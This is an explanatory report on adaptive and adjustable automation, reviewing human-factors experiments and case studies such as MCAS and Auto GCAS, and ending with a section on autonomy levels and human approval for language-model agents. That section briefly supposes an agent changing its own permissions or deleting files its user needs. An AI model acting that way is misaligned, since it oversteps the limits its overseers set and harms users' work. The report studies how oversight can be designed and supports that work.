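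Some of the well-timed group's advantage may have come from having more help rather than from the timing. That group had the altitude hold for 40 minutes, the badly timed group had it for 20, and the third group never had it. The experiment also did not test leaving the altitude hold on for the whole hour, which is the fixed design an airline would probably consider first.

### Help when needed, or help all the time

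A few experiments include an aid that is always on. Hilburn and colleagues (1997) gave experienced air traffic controllers a tool that calculated descent paths and suggested ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft. The controllers worked without it, with it all the time, and with it only in heavy traffic. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) reports that mental workload rose least when the tool appeared only in heavy traffic. One plausible reason is that controllers have to read and judge advice even when they don't need it.

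*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) compared manual control, static automation and adaptive automation. Both kinds of automation beat manual control. People were better at noticing changes and had a lower workload with adaptive automation than with static automation.

These results are the best evidence that adaptation can add to the benefit of automation. But each experiment compared adaptation with only one fixed aid, not with the best of several. In the hospital's figures, switching beats approval by 32 minutes and the veto by 24, so even a sound experiment would exaggerate the gain if it compared switching only with approval.

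The evidence on physiological triggers is harder to use. The National Academies cite Wilson and Russell (2007) among the studies in which a mix of human and automated control improved performance, but do not say what the improvement was measured against. The experiment by Prinzel and colleagues described earlier supports using brain activity to time switches, but it had no group with a constant level of automation.

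### Varying the level and the time together

Most experiments vary either how much of a task is automated or how long the automation runs. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied both. Participants' main task was to control a changing display, and they also watched a gauge. Automation at a low, intermediate or high level ran the main task 20, 40 or 60% of the time, and participants did it by hand the rest of the time. The baselines were manual control and full automation.

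The two choices had largely separate effects:

- **The level** mainly determined performance on the main task and situation awareness. Low-level automation gave the best performance, and intermediate levels gave the best awareness, though the extra awareness did not improve performance or reduce workload.
- **The share of time under automation** mainly determined how much workload people felt and how well they watched the gauge. More automated time left them more attention for it.

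The level of automation that gave the best performance did so at a different share of time under automation from the one that was best overall. A team therefore can't find the best level in one trial and the best timetable in another and assume that the two will work well together.

*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis on the same design, tested five levels of automation with 30 participants. The best level was batch processing, in which the human makes the choices and the computer carries them out. The best share of automated time was 100%, which means no switching.

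That result counts against only one kind of adaptation, in which the level of automation changes on a timetable regardless of how busy people are. The experiment cannot show what a well-timed change would do. Its most useful lesson for a designer is that the choice of level affects performance more than the schedule does, so a clever schedule is unlikely to make up for a poor level.

### Which stages adapt well

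In a 2002 study published by NASA, Kaber and colleagues tested whether adaptive automation suits some stages of a task better than others. Forty students, in five groups of eight, cleared aircraft to land in a simplified air traffic simulation. They could see only a small part of the radar screen at a time and had to move this window to find aircraft.

Four groups had an aid that switched on and off, and the fifth worked by hand throughout.

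| Stage | What the aid did |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Moved the window around the screen |
| Analysing it | Listed every aircraft with its speed, distance and risk of collision |
| Choosing an action | Listed the aircraft in order of priority |
| Carrying it out | Issued the clearance after one click instead of two |

Everyone also watched a gauge, and the system used their performance on it to estimate their workload. The aid came on when a person's score fell one standard deviation below their own average from practice, and went off when it rose one standard deviation above that average. The aid was on for about 26% of the time, but this varied widely between people.

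The researchers concluded that people adapt better when an adaptive aid gathers information or carries out actions than when it analyses or decides. In the second trial, students whose aid carried out actions did better in the minutes they worked manually than the group that had no aid. Ratings of overall workload did not differ significantly between the adaptive groups and the manual one.

Unequal traffic is a serious problem for the comparison between stages. The simulation showed five aircraft at a time to the groups whose aid gathered information or carried out actions, and six to the groups whose aid analysed or decided. The researchers chose these numbers to even out the workload, based on ratings from four people in a preliminary test. But the score was the percentage of aircraft cleared, and the two stages that seemed best suited to adaptive automation were those with less traffic.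 The difference between stages in aircraft cleared while the aid was on was also not significant at the usual 5% level.

The study does not show whether adaptive automation works better than fixed automation, because no group worked with an aid that stayed on. The researchers ran a fully automatic version without people to find the highest score the automation could reach.

### What the 2025 meta-analysis adds

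Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined results from experiments published between January 2000 and August 2025. The search found 280 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant work, Johnson read about 50 articles in full and kept 35. Each had to test people, compare an adaptive condition with a non-adaptive one, and report enough statistics to calculate an effect size.

The results are in standard deviations, and a positive number favours adaptive automation. For workload, this means that people reported less of it.

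| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider; no figures given |

These results don't clearly answer the first question, because the non-adaptive condition could be either fixed automation or manual work, and Johnson pooled the two. Suppose 20 of the studies used a manual baseline and found an effect of 0.60, while 15 used good fixed automation and found none. With equal weights, the average would be 0.34, almost the same as the reported figure for performance. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't establish whether adaptation adds anything to a good fixed level of automation.

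It can't settle the second question either, because Johnson counted a system as adaptive whether the machine or the user changed the level, and gave no separate averages for the two kinds.

Johnson's averages also call for caution because the paper does not report how many studies lie behind each one or how much their results disagreed, although Johnson promises statistics on this in the method section. The paper lists only 22 references, several of them reviews or works of theory, so readers cannot identify the 35 studies and recalculate the effects without the manual baselines. Johnson also concludes that triggers based on the operator's state gave the strongest gains and those based on performance the weakest, but gives no figures for any type of trigger.

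### Who should make the change

Calhoun's 2021 paper reviewed studies comparing adaptable with adaptive automation. According to the National Academies' summary, when operators changed the level of automation themselves, they generally had less workload, performed better and preferred the arrangement. Calhoun also warned that the research base was limited.

In 2012, Sauer and colleagues ran one of the direct comparisons of adaptive and adjustable automation, under different levels of environmental stress. Johnson reports that under low stress, no mode was clearly better for performance on the main task. Under high stress, people who controlled the automation themselves used more active strategies and felt more confident. In this experiment and a later one, automation that stepped in when performance dropped sometimes made people feel more tired and anxious and made their workload feel heavier.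 Operators may feel reprimanded when the machine takes over just after a mistake.

Those findings favour operator control more for how people feel and work than for what they achieve. Two other experiments gave the system the initiative and varied only whether people had to obey it, and they had opposite results.

Kaber and Riley, in *Adaptive Automation of a Dynamic Control Task*, tested six students who eliminated moving targets while watching a gauge. When a student's gauge score fell by more than a fifth, the computer told one group to automate the target task and advised the other to do so. When the score recovered, it told or advised them to return to manual control. During manual periods, the students who had to obey eliminated more targets than those who were only advised. Kaber and Riley suggest that the advised students wasted attention deciding whether to follow the advice. These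 students also saw little reason to return to manual control once the automation was on.

Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, used a similar pair of tasks with 40 novices, including a control group without automation. The others did one trial in which the computer suggested using the automation and one in which it ordered them to. While the automation was on, they performed better when the computer had suggested it. Clamann had expected suggestions to be a particular burden when the automation analysed information or made decisions, but found no sign of this.

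Clamann's experiment deserves more weight because it was much larger and compared each person with themselves. But the two experiments do not directly contradict each other, because orders worked better during manual periods in the smaller one, while suggestions worked better during automated periods in the larger one. In the US Army aviator study described earlier, voluntary handoffs also worked better, at least for understanding the situation.

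### When operators leave the level alone

Giving operators control over the level of automation works only if they use it. The National Academies, citing a 1999 article by Kaber and Riley, warn that operators can be too busy to change the level. Vogl and colleagues make the same point about pilots.

In *Dynamic Function Allocation for Naval Command and Control*, Morgan, Cook and Corbridge tested two Royal Navy officers with long experience of air defence and two people with none. Each defended a group of ships against 44 threats in half an hour, once by hand and once with the option of passing threats to a computer. Both officers and one novice passed some threats to the computer. When they did, a higher share of the weapons they assigned by hand hit their targets, and they said they had more time to study the situation.

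The other novice never used the computer. He thought he was coping and could do the job better than the machine, and his results were about the same in both runs. The trial had only four participants, so it illustrates a risk but can't show how common it is. However, the students in the experiment by Bailey and colleagues also made little use of their automation key.

In these cases people stayed with manual control, while Kaber and Riley's students stayed with automation. Both results suggest that operators tend to keep whatever mode they are in. A trial of adaptable automation should therefore start some participants in each mode and compare how often they leave it. If the hospital started every clerk on approval, it could easily mistake this tendency to stay for a preference.

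### Mixed schemes and plays

Miller and colleagues (2005), as cited by the National Academies, recommended mixing the two approaches, as the hybrid schemes described earlier do. The right mixture depends on the operator's workload and competence and on how predictable the automation is.

Another method settles most of the decision beforehand by using plays. A play is a named template for reaching a goal, like a move that a sports team has practised. It specifies which subtasks the machine will do, which methods it may use and what it must leave to the person. The operator calls the play and can add restrictions, and the machine makes the remaining choices within those limits.

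An operator of several drones might call a "search" play, mark an area and forbid flights over a village. The software would then divide the area and plan the routes. Without the play, the operator would have to set the level of automation separately for navigation, sensors and spacing on every drone.

The hospital could have a "Monday backlog" play. While it was active, the system would book free appointments unless a clerk vetoed them, instead of waiting for approval. Anything linked to an operation would still need approval, and the play would end after two hours unless a clerk renewed it. A busy clerk would only have to choose the play, because the hospital would have worked out the details at a quieter time.

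Experiments cited by the National Academies found that plays reduce workload, even in unpredictable conditions and in situations the designers had not written the plays for. Other studies found that plays worked for controlling several uncrewed aircraft at once.

These results mostly concern workload, and the committee names the effect of plays on situation awareness as a research gap. Operators who give short commands tend to queue up more tasks, and may then be less likely to notice when a task needs attention. Plays also help only operators who call them. A system that suggests plays would help with this, but it would interrupt the operator.

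### What changing the level costs

People have to adjust each time the automation changes, and frequent changes can make a scheme look better on average while making the handoffs worse. Hadley, Prinzel and colleagues showed this in *Behavioral, Subjective, and Psychophysiological Correlates of Various Schedules of Short-Cycle Automation*. Nine graduate students took turns with a computer to keep a drifting target centred, on cycles of 15, 30 or 60 seconds.

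| Cycle | Average tracking error | Error in the first five seconds after getting the task back |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 10.9 | 23.3 |
| 30 seconds | 13.7 | 19.3 |
| 60 seconds | 14.0 | 17.8 |

The 15-second cycle had the lowest average error but the highest error just after a handoff. A team that compared only average error would choose the schedule with the most error after handoffs, which could be dangerous if something urgent happened just as a person resumed the task. Participants reported the least workload with the 60-second cycle.

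A change in automation surprises participants more when the system gives no notice. They may be looking elsewhere, or halfway through an action that the machine then repeats. In the air traffic study by Kaber and colleagues, the experimenters switched the aid on and off without warning, so the results may understate how well adaptation could work with a better handoff.

**Losing track of the mode** means people no longer know who is doing what. If a clerk believes the software is waiting for approval when it is counting down to a booking, the clerk's silence, meant to withhold approval, lets the booking go through. Johnson describes a study in which the automation changed so often, or for such unclear reasons, that users wondered whether it was faulty.

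**An aid can worsen the measure that triggers it.** In the air traffic study, the aid that listed aircraft details gave people more to read, and they watched the gauge less well while the aid was on. The rule returned the task only when their gauge score improved, on the assumption that help would improve it. Anyone who received this aid was therefore likely to keep it, because the aid made them look overloaded. In the earlier CODA example, help lowered the score that triggered it, so the system switched back and forth instead of getting stuck.

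Adaptable systems and those that ask permission give the operator **extra decisions**, which take time even when the operator changes nothing. In the hospital example, switching saved 24 minutes a day compared with the veto. If each change takes the clerks five minutes of reorientation and rechecking, four changes a day reduce that saving to 4 minutes, and six make switching 6 minutes slower than the veto.

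Adaptive and adjustable autonomy give developers **more states to test**. If three booking functions can each be at one of two levels, the software has 2³ = 8 modes and 8 × 7 = 56 possible changes from one mode to another. With five functions, it has 32 modes and 992 changes. A fault may appear only in one of these changes, such as when a clerk cancels a booking just as the mode switches. Using four plays, each a fixed combination of levels, would reduce the changes to 12, while a fixed design has none.

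The effect on skills remains uncertain. Periods of manual work should keep operators in practice, and the National Academies cite a 2016 study that found they did. But only two of Johnson's 35 studies had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and static support, and the other suggested a slight loss of skill after adaptive support. None of the 35 measured skill over the long term.

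### Experts and working systems

Much of this evidence comes from students who learned a simulated task within a few hours. An important exception is the experiment by Hilburn and colleagues, which tested controllers and reported lower workload as the benefit. The experiment on well-timed and badly timed changes tested 24 pilots, but fewer than half had an instrument rating, and they spent an hour at a computer without the consequences of a real flight.

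Aviation researchers have discussed adaptive automation far more than they have tried it. For their 2024 review, Vogl and colleagues searched for work from 2014 to 2023 and narrowed 2,555 results to 133 articles. Only 13 of these applied adaptive automation in aviation. Most of the others were reviews, design specifications or arguments about what such a system might do.

Recent trials with professionals have not shown how adaptive or adjustable autonomy compares with fixed automation. CODA's trial and the Army aviator study had no fixed mode for comparison, and the STAR-SKY pilot study compared systems with different capabilities.

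The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System shows that adaptive automation can work in service. The National Academies report that it has been credited with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. Its task is unusually well suited to adaptation. The trigger is a physical event that the aircraft can calculate, the remedy is a single manoeuvre, and a pilot who has lost consciousness or has not seen the ground cannot be asked to choose a level of automation. A rule that changes a clerk's or controller's work many times a day has none of these advantages.

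## Moving from simulator to field and retesting after changes

Suppose the hospital's veto design passes its trial. The clerks in that trial handled copies of old letters for a few sessions and knew researchers were watching. In service, clerks will handle real letters for months, interrupted by phone calls, and the software will have to process cases the simulation didn't include. The hospital can limit the risk by giving the software its authority in steps.

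| Step | What the software does | Evidence needed to advance | Condition for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running silently | Chooses an appointment for each real letter but shows the choice only to the developers | No dangerous error in 3,000 letters, and at most 2% errors of any kind | A dangerous error sends it back to development |
| Advising | Shows its choice to the clerk, who makes the booking | Clerks reject most wrong suggestions and few right ones | Clerks make more mistakes with the advice than without it |
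| Acting after approval | Books when the clerk approves | Clerks still catch errors as often after three months as they did in the trial | The catch rate falls, or clerks approve faster than they can read |
| Acting within limits | Books ordinary appointments unless a clerk vetoes, and waits for approval if an operation is involved | A new trial before the limits widen | Errors rise, or bookings arrive faster than clerks can check them |

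These thresholds are invented, and each team would have to set its own.

During the silent run, the developers compare the software's choice with the clerk's booking. A third person judges the disagreements, since the clerk may have been wrong. If one letter in 1,000 led to a dangerous error, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 letters would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none in 3,000 letters is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate of dangerous errors is below one in 1,000.

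A silent run can't show how clerks react to the software. It also hides errors that build on one another, because the software always works from the appointment book that the clerks have kept. If it chooses the wrong clinic, that choice never enters the book, so it can't affect how the software handles the next letter. In service, the same mistake would take up an appointment that another patient needed.

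The hospital ruled out using advice permanently because clerks would be too slow, but one clinic could use it for a few weeks. The approval step has to last longer because clerks may check less carefully as the months pass.

Complaints are a poor way to detect booking errors, since many patients won't know that their booking is wrong. An auditor should check a random sample of the software's choices. If the software gets 2% wrong, a sample of 1,000 choices will contain about 20 errors and will rarely contain more than 33 by chance. The hospital could return to the previous step whenever an audit finds more than 33.

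The hospital must also be able to return from veto to approval in practice. If managers have already cut from the rota the staff hours that the veto saves, the hospital can't switch back the next morning.

### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that can cause blindness. The National Academies describe a deep-learning system that detected it about as accurately as human specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. They cite a 2020 field study by Beede and colleagues that traced the failure to conditions in the clinics. For example, some clinics could not darken a room for eye photography, so the software rejected many pictures as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections also delayed screening.

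Neither problem affects accuracy on a set of good photographs. Suppose such a system rejects one in five pictures and answers correctly for 95% of the rest. Only 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of patients then get a correct answer, and someone has to decide what happens to those whose pictures it rejects.

A silent run inside the clinics would have exposed the bad photographs and slow connections, but not how nurses and patients respond to a rejected picture, which can be observed only when the result affects someone's care. Beede and colleagues recommended field research with users before and alongside the technical tests, and noted that nobody required it. The National Academies contrast this case with the successful clinical systems in a 2021 study by Singer and colleagues, whose developers had worked iteratively with users.

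### Google's commuters

Google discovered a problem with its self-driving software in a trial that began in autumn 2012, when it lent the cars to people outside the development team. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's car project, describes the trial in *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015).

The volunteers were Google employees who used the company's Lexus cars for the motorway part of their commute. They drove to the motorway, merged, settled into one lane and switched the system on. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and that they had to watch the road all the time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew a camera would record them.

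The volunteers all said the system made their commute less stressful and tiring, but they did not pay attention as they had promised. One turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, a Reuters story in Arab News, reports that the company gave up on having drivers take over a couple of days after a tester fell asleep, and dates the filmed tests to 2013.

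Google considered how to keep drivers engaged and looked at research on how long they need to take back control. In one study, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In another, some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert, during which a car at 65 miles per hour covers about 0.3 miles. The company decided to build cars that would never need a passenger to drive. It also liked the idea of serving people who cannot drive.

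Waymo (2020) classes the abandoned system as level 3 on the SAE scale, at which the car drives and a person takes over on request. But the instruction to watch the road constantly fits level 2 better. The volunteers treated the system as if it did not need supervision, although it did.

The trial shows that warnings, signed promises and a camera do not guarantee that drivers pay attention. Waymo does not report how many people took part or how often they looked away, so the trial cannot be used to estimate how common inattention was. It also does not show that every design with driver takeover must fail, since Waymo does not describe testing a version with better safeguards against inattention.

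Removing the driver led to a product with a good safety record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four areas, counting crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. The comparison is with ordinary driving, so it doesn't show how the cars would have performed with good human supervision. The institute also warns that the federal system for collecting crash data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Without better data, a regulator could be slow to notice that a company should step back.

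### MCAS: more authority, the same assumptions

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push its nose up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, without requiring the pilots' approval.

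The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how MCAS's authority grew. In the first design, MCAS worked only at higher speeds and in conditions airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft's certification, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act repeatedly, moving the stabiliser again five seconds after the pilots corrected it if the sensor still showed a steep angle.

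*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines how Boeing judged the danger of MCAS acting when it should not. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the resulting movement, correct it immediately and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. It therefore rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". After Boeing redesigned MCAS, pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

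In these simulator sessions, Boeing made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the faulty angle-of-attack sensor that caused the failure. On a real aircraft, such a fault also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produces warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. An airline crew would therefore have to recognise several problems at once, rather than the single problem the test pilots faced.

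By November 2012, Boeing had evidence that a slow response to MCAS could be fatal. One of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to react to it in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". An internal document later put the typical reaction time at about 4 seconds. According to the House committee, Boeing never gave the simulator finding to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and no specific rule required it to.

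A faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on three flights. On the first, a Lion Air crew eventually switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely. The next day, 29 October 2018, another crew fought more than 20 automatic movements before the same aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew also switched off the motor, but the nose was already so far down that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The motor later came back on, MCAS acted again, and 157 people died. The NTSB found that the crews' responses differed on all three flights and that none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions.

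Those assumptions could have been tested by having airline pilots fly a simulation with a false sensor reading, without telling them what would fail. But one success would not have been enough, since the first Lion Air crew to face the failure saved the aircraft.

News of the redesign also did not reach everyone who needed it. Senior managers approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

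Boeing maintains that it told regulators about MCAS's wider operating range many times and that FAA staff observed it in flight tests. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes an official review that partly supports this. FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the people approving pilot training did not, and Boeing had not updated the certification documents. A later audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process still left MCAS significantly misunderstood.

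The FAA (2022) lists three faults in the original MCAS: it relied on a single sensor, gave repeated commands and had too much authority over the stabiliser. Boeing had avoided all three in the MCAS it built for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, acted once per activation and had limited power, and a pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

### Ground-collision avoidance: measuring unwanted interventions

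The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) also takes control without the pilot's approval, but its developers measured what pilots did instead of assuming it. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment when recovery is possible, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) lists the project's design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because a system that made things worse or interrupted missions would be unacceptable however many crashes it prevented. Pilots can switch the system off.

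The developers of an Air Force collision avoidance system had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable continuing, to find out when an automatic recovery would be a nuisance. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. A recovery is a nuisance if it starts before pilots would act, but it must start while the aircraft can still avoid the ground. The time between these two limits is called the nuisance budget.

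Suppose the budget is 1.5 seconds. If errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the autopilot can shift the start of the recovery by up to half a second either way, the designers can aim for 0.75 seconds before the last possible moment. The recovery will then start between 0.25 and 1.25 seconds before that moment, which is within the budget. If the errors can reach a full second either way, no setting will both avoid nuisances and prevent every crash. The flight tests therefore measured how much each part of the system contributed to the error.

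The team simulated every test run before flying it. On the first flights, the crew had at least 4 seconds to recover if the system did nothing. For selected runs, the team reduced this margin to 3, 2 and then 1.5 seconds, and stopped earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. A control room monitored each run and could call it off.

Dives at a mountain show whether the system acts when it should, but not how often it interrupts normal flying. The plan therefore had separate blocks of flights to check for unwanted interventions, first in structured tests and then in freer flying. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes a final low-level flight through the canyons of the Sierra Nevada for the same purpose.

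Testing also convinced the developers that letting the pilot override the system at any time, as they had at first, made it less safe. According to the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, the team found that even a slight push in the wrong direction during a recovery could take the aircraft below its minimum safe height.

Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's combat aircraft, reports 103 test flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure by autumn 2010. If those recoveries were typical of real ones, the true failure rate was probably below about 1 in 560. Later testing led to further design changes. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* mentions adjustments to the predicted paths, the recoveries and the height margins to protect pilots in more situations and reduce unwanted interventions.

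The system entered service on the F-16 in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since then. The laboratory estimates that it can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The F-35 has had it since 2019.

These are good results, though the published record does not include a rate of unwanted interventions in service. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The researchers warn that pilots may come to trust it too much and fly more aggressively. Pilots could also use the arrows on their display, which show when a recovery is near, to fly closer to the ground. Testing before release could not show whether ordinary pilots would do this over years of use.

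### Why a better model needs another trial

A more accurate model can change how carefully people check its output, though developers often treat it as a safe update. The National Academies cite Endsley's "automation conundrum": the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when they need to.

Suppose an update halves the hospital software's error rate, from 2% to 1%, and clerks used to catch 70% of errors.

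| | Errors in 1,000 bookings | Share that clerks catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 70% | 6 |
| New model, same checking | 10 | 70% | 3 |
| New model, less checking | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| New model, much less checking | 10 | 20% | 8 |

The update reduces the errors that reach patients only if clerks still catch more than 40% of them. In general, with *e* for the error rate and *c* for the catch rate:

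*Lowest acceptable new catch rate = 1 − (1 − old c) × old e ÷ new e*

Only another trial with clerks can measure the new catch rate. The kinds of errors may also change. If the old model mostly chose the wrong clinic and the new one sometimes chooses the wrong patient, clerks who learned to check the clinic will check the wrong field.

A full trial after every update is impractical, however. If the software changes weekly and each trial takes 72 clerks who haven't seen the planned failure, the hospital will soon run out of eligible clerks. It can combine updates to the model into a few releases a year and choose a test that suits what changed in each one.

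| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Correction to a log that clerks never see | Software tests |
| New model behind the same screen | Silent run, then a trial of whether clerks catch its errors |
| Shorter countdown or rearranged screen | Trial with clerks |
| Permission to book appointments for operations | Hazard assessment, trial with errors of that kind, then all four steps |
| Same software at another hospital | Silent run on that hospital's letters, then the later steps |

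By this standard, the MCAS redesign belonged in the fourth row. The last row covers changes that developers can miss because they did not make them. Even at the original hospital, the patients, letters or clinics may change and the model's accuracy can then drift, so the audits have to continue for as long as the software is in use.

### Criticism of staged military testing

The US Defense Department has traditionally tested a technology in two stages, with developmental tests early on and operational tests as the design matures. A National Academies committee considered this reasonable for software that always behaves the same way, but judged in 2022 that it would not work for systems with embedded AI. Developers update such systems constantly, and a small change can have unexpected effects after the operational test. The committee also criticized the two stages for not explicitly testing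 for an AI system's blind spots, and the department for having no system to check periodically whether accuracy had drifted.

The National Academies want tests with users before each software update, particularly if it changes what users see or how the system behaves. These tests should establish how easily users can anticipate and detect unexpected behaviour, and how quickly the software's maintainers can correct it. Some faults will still be found only once the system is in use, so the committee also asks for a database where users can report them.

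The committee also proposes further trials with people whenever software changes in a "meaningful" way, but acknowledges that the word still needs a definition. A developer under pressure to release will be tempted to define it narrowly, so the team should write the definition before the first release, as it does with its acceptance rule.

### What rules and standards ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses changing autonomy in its concept paper on AI. Veyrié and colleagues still used the second issue, published in 2024, as their regulatory guide in June 2026. In that issue, Level 2 covers AI that cooperates or collaborates with people under human oversight. At Level 2B, the human and the AI can also reassign tasks between them in real time, and they must keep communicating and share an understanding of the situation.

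Under the guidance, developers should document how tasks are divided, preserve human oversight and give users timely information they can understand. The guidance distinguishes a division fixed in advance from one that changes in use, so an aviation team that replaced a fixed veto with a scheme that the system adjusts would have to rewrite this part of its case. Veyrié and colleagues describe CODA as an early exploration of such a design, not a mature Level 2B system.

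The US standard ANSI/HFES 400 defines human readiness levels, which rate a team's progress in fitting a system to its users on a scale from 1 to 9. They help identify products whose technology is ready but which nobody has tested with operators. A team should reassess the level after a major update because the evidence for the old rating came from a different version.

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems calls for testing after changes to a system, to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. Repeating the software tests might satisfy the directive, but it would not show whether operators still catch the new version's mistakes.

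## Varying autonomy while developing AI agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools that let it write code, operate a computer or run a workflow such as paying invoices. Developers can change the agent's autonomy by editing a few settings, so they can test one model at many levels without building a prototype for each.

Three things determine how far such an agent acts alone:

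- **Permissions:** which tools, files and accounts it can use.
- **Approval points:** which actions wait for a person.
- **Its own decisions to ask:** how often it stops when no rule requires it to.

Developers set permissions and approval points directly. They can only influence how often the agent asks, through its instructions and training.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing tool with two autonomy settings. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", the agent edits the user's project files by itself, but waits for confirmation before it changes anything elsewhere or submits a computing job. One reason for limiting edits is that an agent able to write anywhere could change its own permissions.

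### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues name each of their five levels of autonomy after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with a single request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plans and directs the work |
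| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, does other tasks, and can take over the agent's |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice on direction | Gives feedback, but cannot take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Supplies or refuses it |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

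Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, and they support this by keeping the model, tools and computer the same at all five levels. The separation is only partial, because a developer can make any capable agent wait for approval but cannot make a weak agent succeed alone at a hard task.

To measure an agent's level, they propose an "assisted evaluation":

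1. Choose a pass mark, such as 80% of a set of tasks.
2. Run the agent without help. If it passes, it is at level 5.
3. If it fails, repeat the tasks with a person, or another AI, who only approves and rejects. If it still fails, let the helper give advice, and then do part of the work.
4. Assign the level from a log of the help the agent had when it passed.

This procedure again partly measures capability. An agent will fail alone and pass with an approver if its developer made it wait for sign-off, or if it gets stuck because it is not good enough. Both kinds of agent end up at level 4, so a team should record separately how much help the agent needs and how much its settings require.

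*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a cheaper method, which scores the code used to run an agent for impact and oversight without running the agent. Feng and colleagues object that the code is not enough to predict how the agent and its user will interact.

They also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed.

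### Lowering autonomy or limiting reach

A 2026 framework by Zheng and colleagues separates autonomy from capability, as described earlier. Under this framework, if the risk is too high even at the lowest level of autonomy it permits, where a person starts every task, the organisation redesigns the application instead of deploying it.

Safin and Balta distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean what the system can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions. Their examples come from fields such as public administration.

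| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Little reach** | Summarises text that a person pastes in | Scans new laws and posts briefings, but cannot change any official record |
| **Much reach** | Updates an official record when told to | Files contracts by itself |

The frameworks suggest different remedies. Suppose a coding agent might delete files that its user needs. Lowering its permitted autonomy means asking a person to approve each deletion. Limiting its reach means moving deleted files to a folder from which the user can restore them, so the agent can keep working without interruption. Zheng and colleagues also consider reversibility, since at their middle level an action needs approval, a way to undo it or some other safeguard. But Safin and Balta make reversibility a separate design choice, which is more useful if people review requests badly.

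### How carefully people review requests

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked most users by default to approve each command or change to a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

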